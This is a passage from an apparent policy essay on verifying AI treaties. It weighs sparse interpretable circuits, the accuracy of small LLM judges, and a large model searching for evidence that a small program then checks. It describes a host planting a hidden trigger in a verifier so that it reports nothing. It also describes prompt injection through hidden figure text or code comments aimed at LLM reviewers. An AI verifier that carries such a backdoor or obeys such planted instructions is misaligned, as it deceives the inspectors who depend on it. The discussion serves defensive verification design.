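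Another circuit detected whether one list was nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and when they tried one, the model closed the nested list incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. An inspector would want this kind of result, because reading the circuit let the researchers predict a failure on inputs that nobody had tested. However, a host that read the same circuit would also learn how to make it fail.

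The parties could use only the circuit as the verifier, which would remove any hidden rule in the rest of the network. But anyone who understands a circuit of 12 nodes could write its rule in a few lines of code. The method would be worthwhile only if circuits stayed readable for tasks that people cannot write rules for, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The bracket circuit and some related parts had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They had picked tasks that looked simple, and they spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, and say that some of it may have no simple description.

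The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a verifier, the extra running time might be acceptable. If an ordinary model takes one second to read a document, a sparse one would take between about 2 and 17 minutes. At the slower speed, it could read a sample of 300 documents in three and a half days. The models' limited ability is a more serious problem than their speed. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

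A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in ordinary models. This is progress, but an inspector would still have to worry about the unexplained weights, because a hidden rule might need only a few of them.

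### How well do small language models judge?

A compact language model can process text and code, but people cannot understand how it does so by reading its parameters. A model with four billion parameters is about as opaque as one with a trillion. The compact model is more practical because it runs on simpler chips and needs less computation for testing and for proving its outputs. By choosing it over a larger model, the parties would accept more errors without gaining a rule they could inspect.

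Two sets of tests give a rough idea of how many more errors a small verifier makes. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters marked answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick the correct one of two pieces of code, or of two test cases for a program. The models could not run the code, and guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives results for the Qwen3 family and for the best model in the code test.

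| Model | Marking answers (*SLMJury*) | Judging code (*CodeJudgeBench*) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 76.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 89.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Not tested | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (size undisclosed) | Not tested | 82.1% |

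When marking answers, the 4-billion-parameter model scored within two percentage points of the best model tested, which had 14 billion. But the judges were given the correct answers, so much of the work was comparison, and a treaty verifier would have no answer key. High scores were also easier to get because most of the answers were right. On one set of mathematics problems, the two models that supplied the answers were right about 95 and 82 percent of the time, so a judge that marked everything "correct" would have scored about 89 percent on that set. Violations in a real inspection would probably be much rarer than wrong answers in this test, so overall accuracy would be an even poorer guide to how many violations a verifier would catch.

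The code test is closer to what a verifier would have to do, and size mattered more there, though not consistently. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters helped more than going from 14 to 32 billion. Newer models of every size would probably score higher, but some weaknesses look relevant to an inspection. Swapping the order of the two candidates changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. When Jiang and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models to score each program separately, about half of the pairs tied. A verifier will usually have only one program and nothing to compare it with.

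Small models also struggled to judge code in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), where even the best model tested, GPT-4-turbo, was often wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that larger judges did better overall, and that a 7-billion-parameter model sometimes missed the main problem in a case despite decent scores. None of the specialised judging models it tested could apply criteria other than those their makers intended, which would be a handicap under a treaty with its own definitions.

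The parties could instead train a small model to answer only one question. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) trained four small models to judge whether code is correct, with fairly stable results across them. Combining several small judges seems less promising. Laddha and colleagues found that a majority vote of three added only 0.06 percentage points and letting the judges debate made them less accurate.

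### Missed violations, false accusations and narrower agreements

Moving a rule's limit can reduce either missed violations, which harm the inspector, or false accusations, which harm an honest host, but it increases the other. With a weak rule, a small reduction in one brings a large increase in the other. Suppose the parties cut the limit in rule 1 of the invented list from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. A cheating host then has to divide its training run into 104 jobs of about 14 hours instead of twelve jobs of five days. This barely slows it, because reloading the weights 103 times takes just under three hours in total. Meanwhile, every honest job between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations now has to pass the remaining rules. If there are 400 such jobs and half of them have heavy traffic and save large files every day, the new limit produces 200 extra false accusations.

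A false accusation does less damage when both parties can read the rule behind it. The host of job B can see that rule 3 caused the verdict and offer more evidence about the file. With a neural verifier, the parties may not know what the host needs to explain.

The parties can also lose by writing a narrower agreement, and this loss never appears in an error rate. A verifier that compares total computation with a cap might be right every time, but only because the negotiators settled for a cap instead of banning dangerous training data. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) notes that nuclear treaties whose checks covered only missiles and bombers left large stockpiles of surplus warheads untouched.

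Both parties must also be willing to publish a simple rule, and the rule can reveal sensitive information, as the attributes of a warhead can. An AI company might object to a traffic limit set just above what its best permitted method needs, because rivals could infer from the limit how much traffic that method needs. If the host vetoes such limits, the agreement covers even less.

### Obeying only the letter of a rule

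A short public rule is easy to satisfy without doing what the parties meant. The host can work out the verdict for any plan before carrying it out, and so choose the easiest plan that passes. In the invented list, the host has to change only one of three facts, and it knows exactly by how much.

A host with a copy of a large verifier could practise against it too, but this would usually take more work. A large verifier that reads code can detect a program's purpose from many clues, such as the structure of the data, the quantity the program is designed to reduce, or the way one job continues another. The host would have to disguise all of these at once, and might not know which disguise had worked or whether it would work again. The large verifier loses this advantage if the host has planted a hidden rule in it.

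Simple rules are easier to repair because an inspector can read the list, anticipate the splitting trick and ask for another rule. But the inspector has to think of the trick first, and both parties have to agree to every change. Agreement may take months, while a host can rewrite its job schedule in an afternoon.

Predictable rules, though, let an honest host be certain in advance that its plans comply and explain why to its own government. A neural verifier that flagged an innocent project after a year of work on it would be hard for any state to accept.

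### Letting a large model search and a small program check

So far the choice has been between a large verifier that can read code and one small enough for people to inspect. It may be possible to use both, if the large model only looks for evidence and a small program decides whether the evidence is good enough.

This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication, regardless of who found the numbers or how.

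Mathematicians now divide work this way on a much larger scale. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules of logic. People can inspect the kernel, and each rival could write its own checker for the same rules, so neither would have to trust the proof's author.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results that an unreleased model had found on long-standing problems. The results came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each (Willison, 2026). In October the company published 722 more manuscripts. It said that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI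 Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

The October release also suggests what happens without a checker. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be right or repairable, but he worries about the results without a Lean proof. People have to check those by reading the arguments themselves, and some mathematicians have found the manuscripts very hard to follow.

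A checker can confirm only the statement it receives. The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI models on a set of 68 open problems, 18 of which it had an AI translate into Lean. It trusts any proof that passes the checks if the problem was translated correctly, but warns that its translations may contain errors. The technology company noze says someone also has to check for extra assumptions slipped into the proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between OpenAI's Lean and written proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

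Inside an information barrier, the large model would read all of the host's evidence and pass the small program a specific claim and the means to check it, rather than a verdict. Suppose the model reads the host's code and finds that each job decrypts a file left by the previous one. It reports where the two files are and how to decrypt the later one. The small program follows these instructions, compares the results byte by byte, and finds that they match. It can then add up the operations in all twelve jobs and show "not compliant". The rule list alone could not have caught this, because it did not specify where to look.

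A harder claim to check might be that a file labelled as a weather forecast is really a language model. The searching model could supply a short program that reads the file as a network, and the checker would use it to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences that neither the host nor the searching model had seen. Always guessing "the" would be right about one time in 20, so a score of one in three would be strong evidence. The parties would have to limit that program to a few thousand bytes, because otherwise it could contain its own language model. The checker would also need enough computing power to run the host's network, which brings back the problem of trusting fast chips.

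In both examples, a rigged searching model cannot create a false accusation, because the evidence would fail the check. The inspector could therefore bring a model it trained in secret and never explain how it works. The host would only have to inspect the checker and limit what leaves the barrier. This also removes many of the disputes that arise when each side brings its own verifier, because the host could not dismiss a flag as a mistake by the inspector's model if the evidence passed the check.

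Some violations don't come with evidence that a small program can check. The searching model might find a page that teaches weapons design, but no short program can confirm what the page teaches. The model could still reduce the amount people have to read. The host might refuse to show an examiner its whole training set but agree to show one page to someone both parties trust.

### When the search finds nothing

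The small program can check evidence that the searching model supplies for a violation, but it has nothing to check if the model reports none. The inspector then doesn't know whether the host is honest or the model missed something. A model with a hidden rule could find real violations in every test and still report nothing when the host used the trigger.

Mathematics has the same gap. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on 372, which does not show that the other 3,600 or so have no solution. A mathematician can sometimes prove that no solution exists, but only for a precisely stated problem. To prove that a data centre contains no disguised training run, the parties would again need an exact definition of every disguise.

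If the inspector trained the searching model, the host has had no chance to plant a rule in it, so a report of no violations is a better sign that there are none. How good a sign depends on how well the model finds violations, which the inspector can estimate with its own test cases. The host could still try to mislead the model through the evidence. Retraction Watch describes a scientific paper with an instruction to give it a good review hidden in one of its figures, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was aimed at language models that reviewers might use. A host could put similar instructions in the comments of its code. The parties could delete all comments before the model reads the code, which might make the model only slightly less accurate. When Jiang and colleagues removed comments from the programs in their test, the judges' accuracy fell by about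 one percentage point on average. The host could still put instructions in variable names or in the data.

The parties can sometimes avoid the problem by making the host prove that its large jobs were permitted, rather than having the verifier look for forbidden training runs. The agreement could require every large job to use a program from an approved list. For each job, the host would show that the program's hash is on the list and that repeating the job gives the same output. A small checker could confirm this for every job in the records, and a missing or failed proof would count against the host.

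A list of approved programs suits a data centre that runs the same few programs all year. It would be a heavy burden on a research laboratory, which writes new code every day and would need approval for each version. Someone would also have to decide which programs belong on the list. A program flexible enough to be useful for research may also be flexible enough to train a forbidden model.
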